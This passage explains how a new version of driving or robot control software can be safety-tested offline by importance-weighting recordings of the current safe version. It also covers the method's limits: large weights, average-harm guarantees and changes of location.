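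Their own method goes further and tests a new version before it has driven at all, using only recordings of the current safe one. It does so by importance sampling, as in the Mcity traffic test, with weights based on how likely the new version would have been to act in the same way. If the current version brakes in 20% of moments of a certain kind and the new one would brake in 40%, each recorded braking counts double. Multiplying these ratios over a run gives a weight $w_t$ at each step, and the expected harm from the new version is

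$$J_{\text{new}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{current}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t w_t c_t\right]$$

where $c_t$ is the harm recorded at step $t$ and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. The company may release the new version once the upper confidence bound on this sum is below the permitted level. A poor simulator doesn't weaken the guarantee, although the company may need more recordings before a version passes.

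The method suits small updates best. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 50 steps, the weight reaches 117, and a few recordings dominate the result. The method also requires a controller that chooses actions with known probabilities, and many driving systems don't have one. The developers must not have trained the new version on the recordings used to test it, and the first version must already be safe. "Safe" here means that average harm stays within the limit, so a system with rare but severe failures could still pass.

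The guarantee also assumes that the location stays the same. It could cover a delivery robot through a series of software updates in one city, but not a move to another city. After a move, the operator would have to lower the speed and start again with new paired trials.
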